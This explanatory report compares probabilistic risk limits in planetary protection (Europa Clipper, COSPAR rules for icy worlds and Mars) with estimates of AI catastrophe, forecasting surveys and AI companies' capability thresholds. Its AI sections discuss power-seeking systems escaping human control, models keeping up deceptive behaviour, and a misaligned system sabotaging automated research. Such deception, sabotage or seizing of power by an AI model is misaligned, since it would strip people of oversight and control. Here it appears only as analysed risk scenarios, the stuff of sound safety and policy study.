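The task group in 2000 had used 0.1 for the corresponding factor, 2,000 times the new figure. It had considered a period of 7,000 years and assumed that the spacecraft might hit an unusually active region. With the new figure, a crash that left debris in only one square would be within the limit even if the crash were certain and the spacecraft heavily contaminated. Debris scattered over many squares is more dangerous, because any of them might be resurfaced. A 1 per cent chance of a crash that spread living microbes over 200 squares would give a risk of about 10⁻⁴.

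The geological model lowered Clipper's calculated risk by two to five orders of magnitude. It is cautious in counting any disturbance of a contaminated square as contact with water, since real transport might take much longer or never happen. It is less cautious in treating every square as equally likely to be disturbed. If some regions are much more active than average, a crash there would be more dangerous than the model implies.

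In November 2018 the project showed the model to outside experts in microbiology, geology and risk analysis. The estimate was then 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, over the limit of 10⁻⁴. The experts accepted the method but thought several assumptions were too pessimistic. The project changed the inputs for the spread of debris, the spacecraft's ricochet angle, and the radiation dose that sterilizes hardware, and the estimate fell below the limit. Brener and Cockell's figure of 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ is less than a quarter of the limit.

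The project changed the inputs after it knew that the mission had failed the test, which is uncomfortable. The old NASA procedure was meant to prevent this by setting the values in advance. The experts may well have been right that the first estimate was too cautious, and the project recorded the changes in an agreement with NASA headquarters. But 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ was close enough to the limit that several reasonable adjustments could bring it under, and a project that has already passed has no reason to look for adjustments that would raise the estimate.

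The radiation dose is the most questionable of the three. The project agreed to treat hardware as sterile after 2.5 Mrad. This dose is common in medical sterilization, and the European Space Agency had also used it for its Jupiter mission, JUICE. JPL engineers had reviewed 130 survival curves and found that most cells that do not form spores died between 1 and 3 Mrad, but they could not reliably extrapolate the curves for the hardiest species. The 2000 task group had assumed that 10 per cent of the organisms in its most resistant class survive 4 Mrad.

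Ordinary cleaning also had little effect on the risk calculated in the biological model. The number of microbes had to fall by more than 11 orders of magnitude before the risk changed. This makes sense if the microbes all share a crash site. The spacecraft has about 7,500 square metres of surface, so at 300 spores per square metre it would carry about 2.25 million spores. The project assumed a deliberately high ratio of 60,000 living microbes for each spore, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ microbes in total. Engineers would have to remove nearly all of them before there was a good chance that none survived.

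The project still had to give the people cleaning the hardware a spore limit. It chose 300 spores per square metre for most surfaces and 1,000 for certain others, such as those that radiation would sterilize before the spacecraft could hit Europa. These numbers came from earlier Mars spacecraft and launch vehicles. The project used the probability calculation to show that the mission as a whole was acceptable, but not to set the limits for most of the hardware.

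### Two tests for icy worlds

COSPAR's planetary protection panel began revising the rules while Clipper was being prepared for launch. *The COSPAR planetary protection policy for missions to Icy Worlds* (Doran, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposed a single approach for all large icy bodies, based on temperature, and gave every icy world a 1,000-year period of biological exploration. Doran and colleagues (2026) revised these proposals after comments from other scientists and set out a two-stage probability calculation. The policy that COSPAR approved in November 2025 includes this calculation.

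COSPAR now asks whether anything from the spacecraft will reach a place warmer than −28 °C, because no known Earth organism can multiply below that temperature. It previously asked about liquid water, but some brines stay liquid below −40 °C yet are uninhabitable because too little of their water is available to living things.

The hardware test comes first. If the probability that any part of the spacecraft reaches such a place within the 1,000 years is below 10⁻⁴, the mission goes in Category II, regardless of how many microbes are on board. Planners have to consider the chance of hitting the target or another moon in the same system, assume the worst conditions for a crash, and estimate how long the ice would take to carry debris down.

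A mission that fails has to pass an organism test, in which the probability that a living microbe reaches such a place must be below 10⁻⁴. Planners can now count cleaning, radiation and the other things that kill microbes. The two tests fit together like this:

P(living microbe arrives) = P(hardware arrives) × P(at least one microbe on it is alive, given that it arrives)

If the hardware has a 10⁻³ chance of reaching warm ice, for example, it fails the hardware test by a factor of ten. The mission can still pass the organism test if the chance that the hardware carries any living microbe on arrival is below 1 in 10. If microbes survive independently of one another, the average number of survivors must be about 0.1 or less. A spacecraft that would otherwise arrive with 1,000 survivors must reduce that number by a factor of about 10,000.

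This answers the objection about shared landing sites well, because the hardware's arrival is a single event for all the microbes on it. The survival estimates are as uncertain as before, but many missions no longer need them. Growth also remains partly in COSPAR's calculation. The organism test concerns the arrival of a living microbe, but COSPAR includes survival and "proliferation" among the factors it tells planners to consider. A project could read that as permission to multiply by a small probability of growth, which is how the 2000 example passed.

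Whether a mission to Ganymede passes depends on the time limit. Analysts for JUICE found that debris would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice warmer than −28 °C, so a mission there can pass easily under a 1,000-year limit but might fail under a 10,000-year one. The 2000 task group's standard for Europa had no time limit. The 2012 committee called its choice of 1,000 years arbitrary. It thought 100 years was too short for exploring the outer planets and saw no sound basis for 10,000 or more.

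COSPAR expects missions to Europa and Enceladus to have trouble with the hardware test because both moons may have water near the surface. Tobie, Bouquet and colleagues (2025) agreed in *Review of the COSPAR Planetary Protection Update for Icy Worlds Exploration* that contamination could reach the moons' oceans in less than 1,000 years, especially through Enceladus's long fractures or Europa's broken-up "chaos" terrain. They also worried about organic material from spacecraft, which could hide signs of life or be mistaken for them. A test that counts only living microbes doesn't cover this material, though COSPAR separately asks these missions for a list of the organic materials they carry.

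The limit also applies to each mission separately, as it did before. The 2012 committee considered 10⁻⁴ consistent with a 1,000-year period if no more than one mission per decade went to each body. At one mission per decade, each body would receive 100 missions. If each mission carried a 10⁻⁴ risk, the total risk to that body would be about 1 per cent, ten times the ceiling that COSPAR set for a planet in 1969.

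### Samples brought back to Earth

The shift towards numbers is less clear in the rules for returning samples. COSPAR's ban on a destructive impact, for example, does not specify an acceptable probability of failure. A presentation to the National Academies described protection of other worlds as quantitative and protection of Earth as qualitative.

An absolute ban shows how seriously COSPAR takes the danger, but engineers can't prove that a seal or a parachute will never fail. They have to decide how reliable these parts must be, and a probability is the natural way to state that. Olsson-Francis, Sephton and colleagues report that the probabilistic approach still applies to returning samples from Mars. The European Science Foundation (2012) had looked at the risk levels that regulators use in other fields in its study of such a mission.

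COSPAR uses six yes-or-no questions to choose between restricted and unrestricted return for samples from icy worlds and small bodies. Planners ask whether the evidence indicates that the body never had liquid water, never had usable energy or never had enough organic matter for life. They also ask whether it later became hotter than 160 °C, whether radiation would have sterilized it, and whether similar material already reaches Earth naturally, for instance in meteorites. A single yes allows unrestricted return. Doran and colleagues originally proposed restricting every sample from an icy world, but the panel chose the questions instead.

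Europa shows why a yes to one question may not be enough to judge a sample safe. Its surface receives 10 to 100 Mrad of radiation a month, easily enough to sterilize ordinary microbes, but the dose falls quickly with depth. Scientists could reasonably answer yes to the question about radiation for ice scraped from the surface and no for a sample from a metre down. COSPAR's definitions name Europa and Enceladus, along with Mars, as bodies whose samples need a restricted return, so nobody should treat a Europa sample as safe because of that one answer. For less familiar bodies, planners may have only the questions to rely on.

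### Calculation as an option for Mars

Mars missions may also be able to use probabilities again. Under COSPAR's current policy, a mission can control contamination either by measuring how clean the spacecraft is or by calculating the probability of contamination. For the calculation, the policy suggests a probabilistic risk assessment or an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the mission meets its goal. NASA's planetary protection handbook (2024) includes both a framework for assessing the risk of forward contamination and guidance on developing an assurance case.

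In April 2026, JPL's *Mathematical modeling and statistics at work in planetary protection* presented a version of the icy-moon limit adapted for Mars. Each mission would have to keep the probability of harmfully contaminating a potentially habitable Martian environment below 10⁻⁴. NASA allowed each Viking spacecraft the same figure, but this version applies only to places where Earth life might grow. To use it, a project has to estimate the chance that microbes from its spacecraft reach such a place, and someone has to decide which parts of Mars qualify.

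## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are calculated and disputed

People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe often have different events in mind, whereas planners of a mission to Europa agree on which event they have to keep unlikely. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists figures that several AI researchers gave in public in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 per cent, but the cited statement included no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with Williams could still have a much lower overall estimate if they expected governments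 to act.

When researchers state only a probability, others cannot check how they reached it. Those who show their working usually multiply the probabilities of several stages, survey experts and forecasters, or model a particular scenario in detail.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems would escape human control, permanently disempower humanity and so destroy its long-term potential. Carlsmith did this by multiplying the probabilities of the stages leading to that outcome. The argument concerns systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these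 APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

| Premise, assuming all those above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
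| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5 per cent and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. By May 2022 the estimate had risen above 10 per cent. Moderate increases in the probabilities of the three middle premises, from 40, 65 and 40 per cent to 50, 80 and 50, would nearly double the product, to 9.9 per cent.

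Some of the inputs are much better supported than others. For the first premise, Carlsmith could draw on investigations of AI progress and on expert opinion. For the third, Carlsmith argued that developers do not directly control or understand the objectives of the systems they train, but that testing, liability and fear of a backlash would discourage them from deploying dangerous systems. The 40 per cent is a judgement about how those considerations balance. The fifth premise has even less support. Carlsmith compares $1 trillion of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is terrible but far short of humanity losing control of its future, and nobody has seen the first kind of disaster grow into the second.

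Experiments can help with some of this. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, including whether AI systems can distinguish training from use, which researchers can test on existing models. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites evidence that models maintain deceptive behaviour 85 per cent of the time, but notes that experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive people or how society would respond. Pg was also only partly testable, because laboratories could test a microbe's tolerance of cold but not whether Mars had anywhere for it to live.

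### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Harrison and North object to treating linked factors as independent. In its simple form, this objection does not apply to Carlsmith's calculation, because he estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

But the numbers are only conditional if the person giving them really imagines the earlier premises coming true and revises the later ones accordingly, which Carlsmith acknowledges is difficult. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, the third, fourth and fifth premises each have an 80 per cent chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Beforehand, each premise looks 45 per cent likely, and multiplying 45 per cent by itself three times gives 9 per cent. The correct answer is

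0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.26

The probabilities should have been 45, 72 and 79 per cent, because each premise that comes true is evidence that AI is hard to control. Someone who forgets to update the probabilities on that evidence would understate the risk almost threefold.

Carlsmith also considers a bias that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People dislike giving very high probabilities, so every extra premise tends to lower the result. If six premises each deserve 95 per cent, the product is 74 per cent. A cautious person who gives each 80 per cent gets 26 per cent, and splitting the same argument into twelve premises at 80 per cent would lower that to 7 per cent.

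A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. If the inputs are right, the product is therefore a lower limit on the risk from power-seeking AI. The 1970s estimates for Jupiter had a similar weakness, since they listed obstacles to growth but no alternative routes.

Carlsmith's main reply is that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. If a catastrophe requires six steps, someone who guesses the overall probability directly may overlook half of them. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of things going well, and tried to make the answers agree. Comparing the original with the version about things going well is useful because a reluctance to give high probabilities should lower the estimate of disaster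 in the first and the estimate of safety in the second. The comparison would be more convincing if different people had made the two estimates, since Carlsmith knew what answer the second had to match.

The reply shows that multiplying the probabilities of stages isn't always misleading, but it doesn't show that 5 per cent was right. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable".

### Surveys and tournaments

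Surveys draw on many people's judgements rather than one person's. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a tournament it ran from June to October 2022. The participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on various dangers to humanity. They forecast the risks and tried to persuade one another.

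Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster's estimate was about an eighth as high, at 0.38 per cent. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

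In 2023 the institute followed this up with a smaller project for people who disagreed strongly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Neither group changed its views much. Lohn cites a 250-fold gap between sceptics, at 0.1 per cent, and a concerned group, at 25 per cent.

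The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's newest results on catastrophe, from a survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked respondents about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the people alive within five years. They gave separate answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

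| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, domain experts put the probability of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 12 per cent, and superforecasters put it at about 2 per cent. Although the two panels differ, four years of fast progress do not seem to have made experts much more pessimistic.

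The survey also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a probability of 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Superforecasters thought this event slightly more likely than experts did, although they thought extinction far less likely. One possible reason is that forecasters can compare the smaller event with past cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, but must rely on their general view of the world to estimate the risk of extinction.

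Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily measure a cause. A world with rapid progress may also be one where companies race each other and governments don't intervene, and those things could raise the risk themselves. Slowing AI down might therefore cut the risk by more or less than the fivefold difference between the forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

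Survey estimates of AI risk depend at least as much on who answers as on what they know. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people answered a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to a Harvard audience before a discussion of the subject, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, but the slightly different wording and the advances in AI between the surveys may also have contributed to the gap. Wording alone can change the results greatly. When the researchers who ran the 2022 tournament asked members of the public about existential risk in two ways, the median answer was 5 per cent with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with the other.

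Different definitions can make it hard to tell whether two groups disagree. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports on 272 experts who took part in a Delphi study, a survey in which people revise their answers after seeing those of the group. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than

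1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

The institute's median expert seems much less worried. That expert gave a 62 per cent chance of the smaller harm event by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a 1 in 4 chance that it would happen by 2031. Together these imply only about a 15 per cent chance by 2031, even though as few as 50 deaths would count as the event.

But the 18 risks are surely linked, so 85 per cent is too high. The Delphi study also counted "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" as catastrophic, and nobody can tell from the totals how much of the gap comes from including them.

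Averaging the answers cannot settle such differences, and a median alone shows neither the disagreement between experts nor each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

### Following a cyberattack from input to output

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts the Europa Clipper team's method, probabilistic risk assessment, to AI. In this version, assessors search systematically for hazards, trace the chain of causes and effects for each, and write down the reasons for their estimates.

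SaferAI, a French non-profit, has helped develop a similar method and applied it to cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first choose representative attacks and break each one into steps. They use threat data, past cases and an expert's review to estimate the harm that attackers would do with little or no AI. Then they estimate how much AI adds to that harm.

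Risk modelers need to link a measurable property of an AI model to what criminals could do with it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the main indicators are scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of AI hacking ability. Experts judge how much a model with a given score would change each step of an attack. Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi study with cybersecurity experts for one scenario, and tried using language models in place of experts to produce more estimates.

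The following example uses invented numbers for a type of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Probability of breaking in | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Probability of then taking over the network | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability that the victim then suffers a loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average loss | $500,000 | $500,000 |
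| Expected loss per year | $50 million | $105 million |

Multiplying the values in the first column gives 100 successful attacks a year, and doing the same in the second gives 210. An analyst would use a range of values for each input. If AI might raise the number of attempts to between 2,200 and 4,000, and the chance of breaking in might be between 0.25 and 0.45, the expected loss is between $55 million and $180 million. Barrett and colleagues estimate how likely the different totals are with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from its range and calculates the result.

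Records of real attacks could support most of the first column, and test scores are also measurements. But the $55 million that AI adds in this example comes entirely from judgements about what a test score means for real crime, which no benchmark measures.

In this respect the AI inputs resemble Pg, but later events can correct them. Companies suffer cyberattacks every day, and the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted $46 billion for 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, and these forecasts can be compared with actual losses in a few years. Still, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that cyber risks change quickly, that data are scarce, and that one attack can spread through many connected systems.

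A model of humans losing control of AI would lack the first column. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused, and concludes that there are too few for a good trend. Even a good trend would describe current AI, not the future systems people are worried about. Analysts could still draw the causal diagram and use it to decide what to investigate, as NASA's planners did when they tested whether microbes could survive in a rocket engine. But they would have to fill in the most important boxes by judgement.

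### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on forecasts of AI catastrophe, though not to such forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, especially when the restriction burdens some people more than others, as limits on open releases of AI models would. They consider an expert's feeling that the risk is 10 per cent a weak justification.

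Estimates of the probability of human extinction caused by AI are subjective and differ by factors of 100 or more. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. A good theory can sometimes replace records. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out civilization, for example, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones occur. There is no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.

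Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we couldn't use forecasters' past records to decide whose estimate to trust, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes people who overestimate rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who makes the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. If the two forecast separate sets of events whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with another.

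Those figures depend on the set-up. Only 1 event in 100 is rare enough for the two forecasters to disagree about it, and luck on the other events hides the difference. Suppose instead that both forecast the same 1,000 rare events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 per cent. About five would happen, but the second forecaster's answers imply ten, a gap that would usually expose the mistake. Someone who gives 1 per cent to events whose true chance is one in a million would be even easier to catch, because the 1 per cent figure would look very doubtful after 300 such events had failed to happen.

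People can detect exaggerated estimates of rare events if they have several hundred independent cases, but they have none for AI catastrophe, and skill with other rare events may not carry over. This repeats the objection that AI catastrophe lacks similar past events, but that objection is strong enough without the hundred million forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. They argue that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that very uncertain forecasters have an incentive to report the average of the probabilities they consider possible, which a few high values can pull well above the median. This last point is a weaker objection than it seems, because someone calculating expected harm should use the average,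 as with Pg.

### Can a government avoid using a probability?

Carlsmith answers doubts about long-range forecasting by arguing that people's actions "will often express 'bets'" about the future even if nobody states a forecast. For example, a government that decides not to restrict AI is also making a bet about the future.

Arithmetic can show what the bet is. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a proposed rule would cost $100 billion and reduce the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth. The rule pays for itself if

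p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $100 billion

which means that p, the probability of catastrophe without the rule, must be above 1 per cent. An official who rejects the rule on grounds of cost is assuming that the risk is below 1 per cent, that the rule would work less well, or that the catastrophe would do less harm. The limit on spores for Mars landers contains a hidden estimate of Pg for the same reason.

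This reply shows that governments cannot avoid the question, because their decisions imply a probability, but it gives no evidence that the probability is right. The reply also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

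People can sometimes choose between policies without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. The next table compares three imaginary rules, again assuming a $100 trillion loss and a one-tenth reduction in risk. It uses Lohn's range of probabilities, from 0.1 per cent for the sceptics to 25 per cent for the concerned group.

| Cost of the rule | Pays for itself if the risk is above | Verdict across the range |
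|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.05% | Worthwhile for both groups |
| $100 billion | 1% | The groups disagree |
| $5 trillion | 50% | Not worthwhile for either group |

A 250-fold disagreement about the risk therefore matters only for the middle rule. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this approach, since they want policies that suit a range of estimates. But they also want policies to be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, which is probably the most important practical difference between the two positions. The $5 billion rule would fail that test unless it had some other benefit, even though the sceptics' estimate would justify it.

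However, the table is only as reliable as its other inputs. One of these is how much a rule would reduce the risk, which may be as hard to estimate as the risk itself. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that there is no clear baseline for measuring the reduction, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building a good product. A range of probabilities will not persuade sceptics who think a rule would do nothing or make matters worse.

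Lohn proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers. Belief is the strength of the evidence that an event will happen, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Their Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because they know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might also have stars.

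An expert who gives a 25 per cent chance of extinction might have strong evidence, with a Belief and a Plausibility of 0.25, or almost none, with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. Governments would want to know which, but they can't tell from a single number, as Harrison and North's thumbtack example also showed. Admitting ignorance makes the estimate more honest, but it also makes the ranking less useful. If officials treat 0.1 and 99.7 per cent as the ends of a range, which Lohn warns is not always legitimate, they can no longer rule out even the $5 trillion rule.

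Stating probabilities also makes people accountable. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that explicit forecasts let others track who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because there are enough of them to check.

### What the record of AI forecasts can show

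In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened.

| Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
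| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. However, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment or economic output.

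Todd attributes many of the early misses to doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did continue, so forecasters who had predicted a slowdown were wrong about several benchmarks at once. The record is good evidence that forecasters misjudged the speed of AI progress in this period, but it contains far fewer independent tests than questions.

It gives some reason to trust superforecasters less on AI, including their low estimates of the probability of extinction. It does not show that the higher estimates are right, because someone who predicts test scores well may still know little about whether people will keep control of the systems that achieve them.

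Forecasts of AI capabilities bear mainly on the first of Carlsmith's premises. If it had been known in 2021 that this premise would come true, the estimate would have risen from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent. The third and fifth premises concern how hard it is to build safe systems and whether a disaster would grow out of control. If only these two change, and the first stays at 65 per cent, raising both from 40 to 80 per cent gives an estimate of 21 per cent, and lowering both to 10 per cent gives 0.3 per cent. Those two judgements alone can account for most of the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics, and Todd's comparison tests neither.

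The speed of AI progress could affect those judgements too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.

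## Capability thresholds as a substitute for probability limits in AI

AI companies have to decide whether to release their models while forecasters disagree by a factor of 100 or more about the chance of catastrophe. The leading companies mostly base the decision on what a model can do. They define an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping someone with basic training to make a biological weapon, and test each new model for it. A model that reaches this capability threshold needs stronger safeguards, and the company can determine this without calculating the probability of a disaster.

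*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes an early and strict form of the rule. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, listed capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one but the required safeguards were working and a follow-up assessment had found that the model needed no further safeguards.

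### The frameworks in force in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but sets no acceptable probability for it. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI had not committed to any level of assurance that the safeguards would work, and had not yet decided how to respond to Critical capabilities.

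That response became a practical question in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Cannot rule out" is a much stricter trigger than "has shown", because it applies even if testers are 80 per cent sure that a model lacks the ability. A company that waits for proof would treat that model as safe.

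Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and said it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. In April 2026 the company introduced "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each serious risk. They choose where each tier begins, but must define it in terms of capabilities, to which they may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Developers must also allow a safety margin, explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and not proceed if it isn't.

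Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in positions where they could do serious damage, and one concerns automated research. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development.

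Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute over this change. The critic Nathan Calvin listed it among Anthropic's failings because the company had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Murray, Davies and Eckman made a related argument in 1967, that NASA should relax its rules because Soviet landers would carry microbes to Mars anyway. Anthropic's version is stronger in one respect, because a company that falls behind may also lose its influence over how others build AI. But it has the same weakness, which is that every developer can use it, and their combined risk may then be far higher than any would have accepted alone. Anthropic says it will state the absolute risk from its models even when its own contribution is small. If comparison with competitors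 plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

### Automated research, from definition to safeguards

The threshold for automated research covers AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Among these fields, Anthropic for now assesses only AI research, which is easier to assess than the others. Faster AI research could also bring all the other dangers sooner.

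Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if it determines that either of these is true:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Anthropic measures the doubling against both the speed it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective computing grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the speed, effective computing grows in one year by as much as it normally would in two, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

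Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026 to settle an awkward case. Suppose effective computing has been growing ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold, but AI systems doing research keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, since ninefold growth is two threefold increases, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but half the company's progress would still come from AI systems, which would give a misaligned system many opportunities for sabotage.

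The revision took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's next risk report covered its models as of 15 July. Anthropic explained the change publicly, and nothing suggests that it made the change to clear a particular model. But a developer that can redefine a threshold a week before applying it faces much the same temptation as the Europa Clipper team, which revised its inputs after the first estimate exceeded the limit.

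The test evidence has been harder to interpret than the definition. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that evidence and found it inadequate (METR 2026). The survey was small, its questions were coarse and badly framed, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated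 research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

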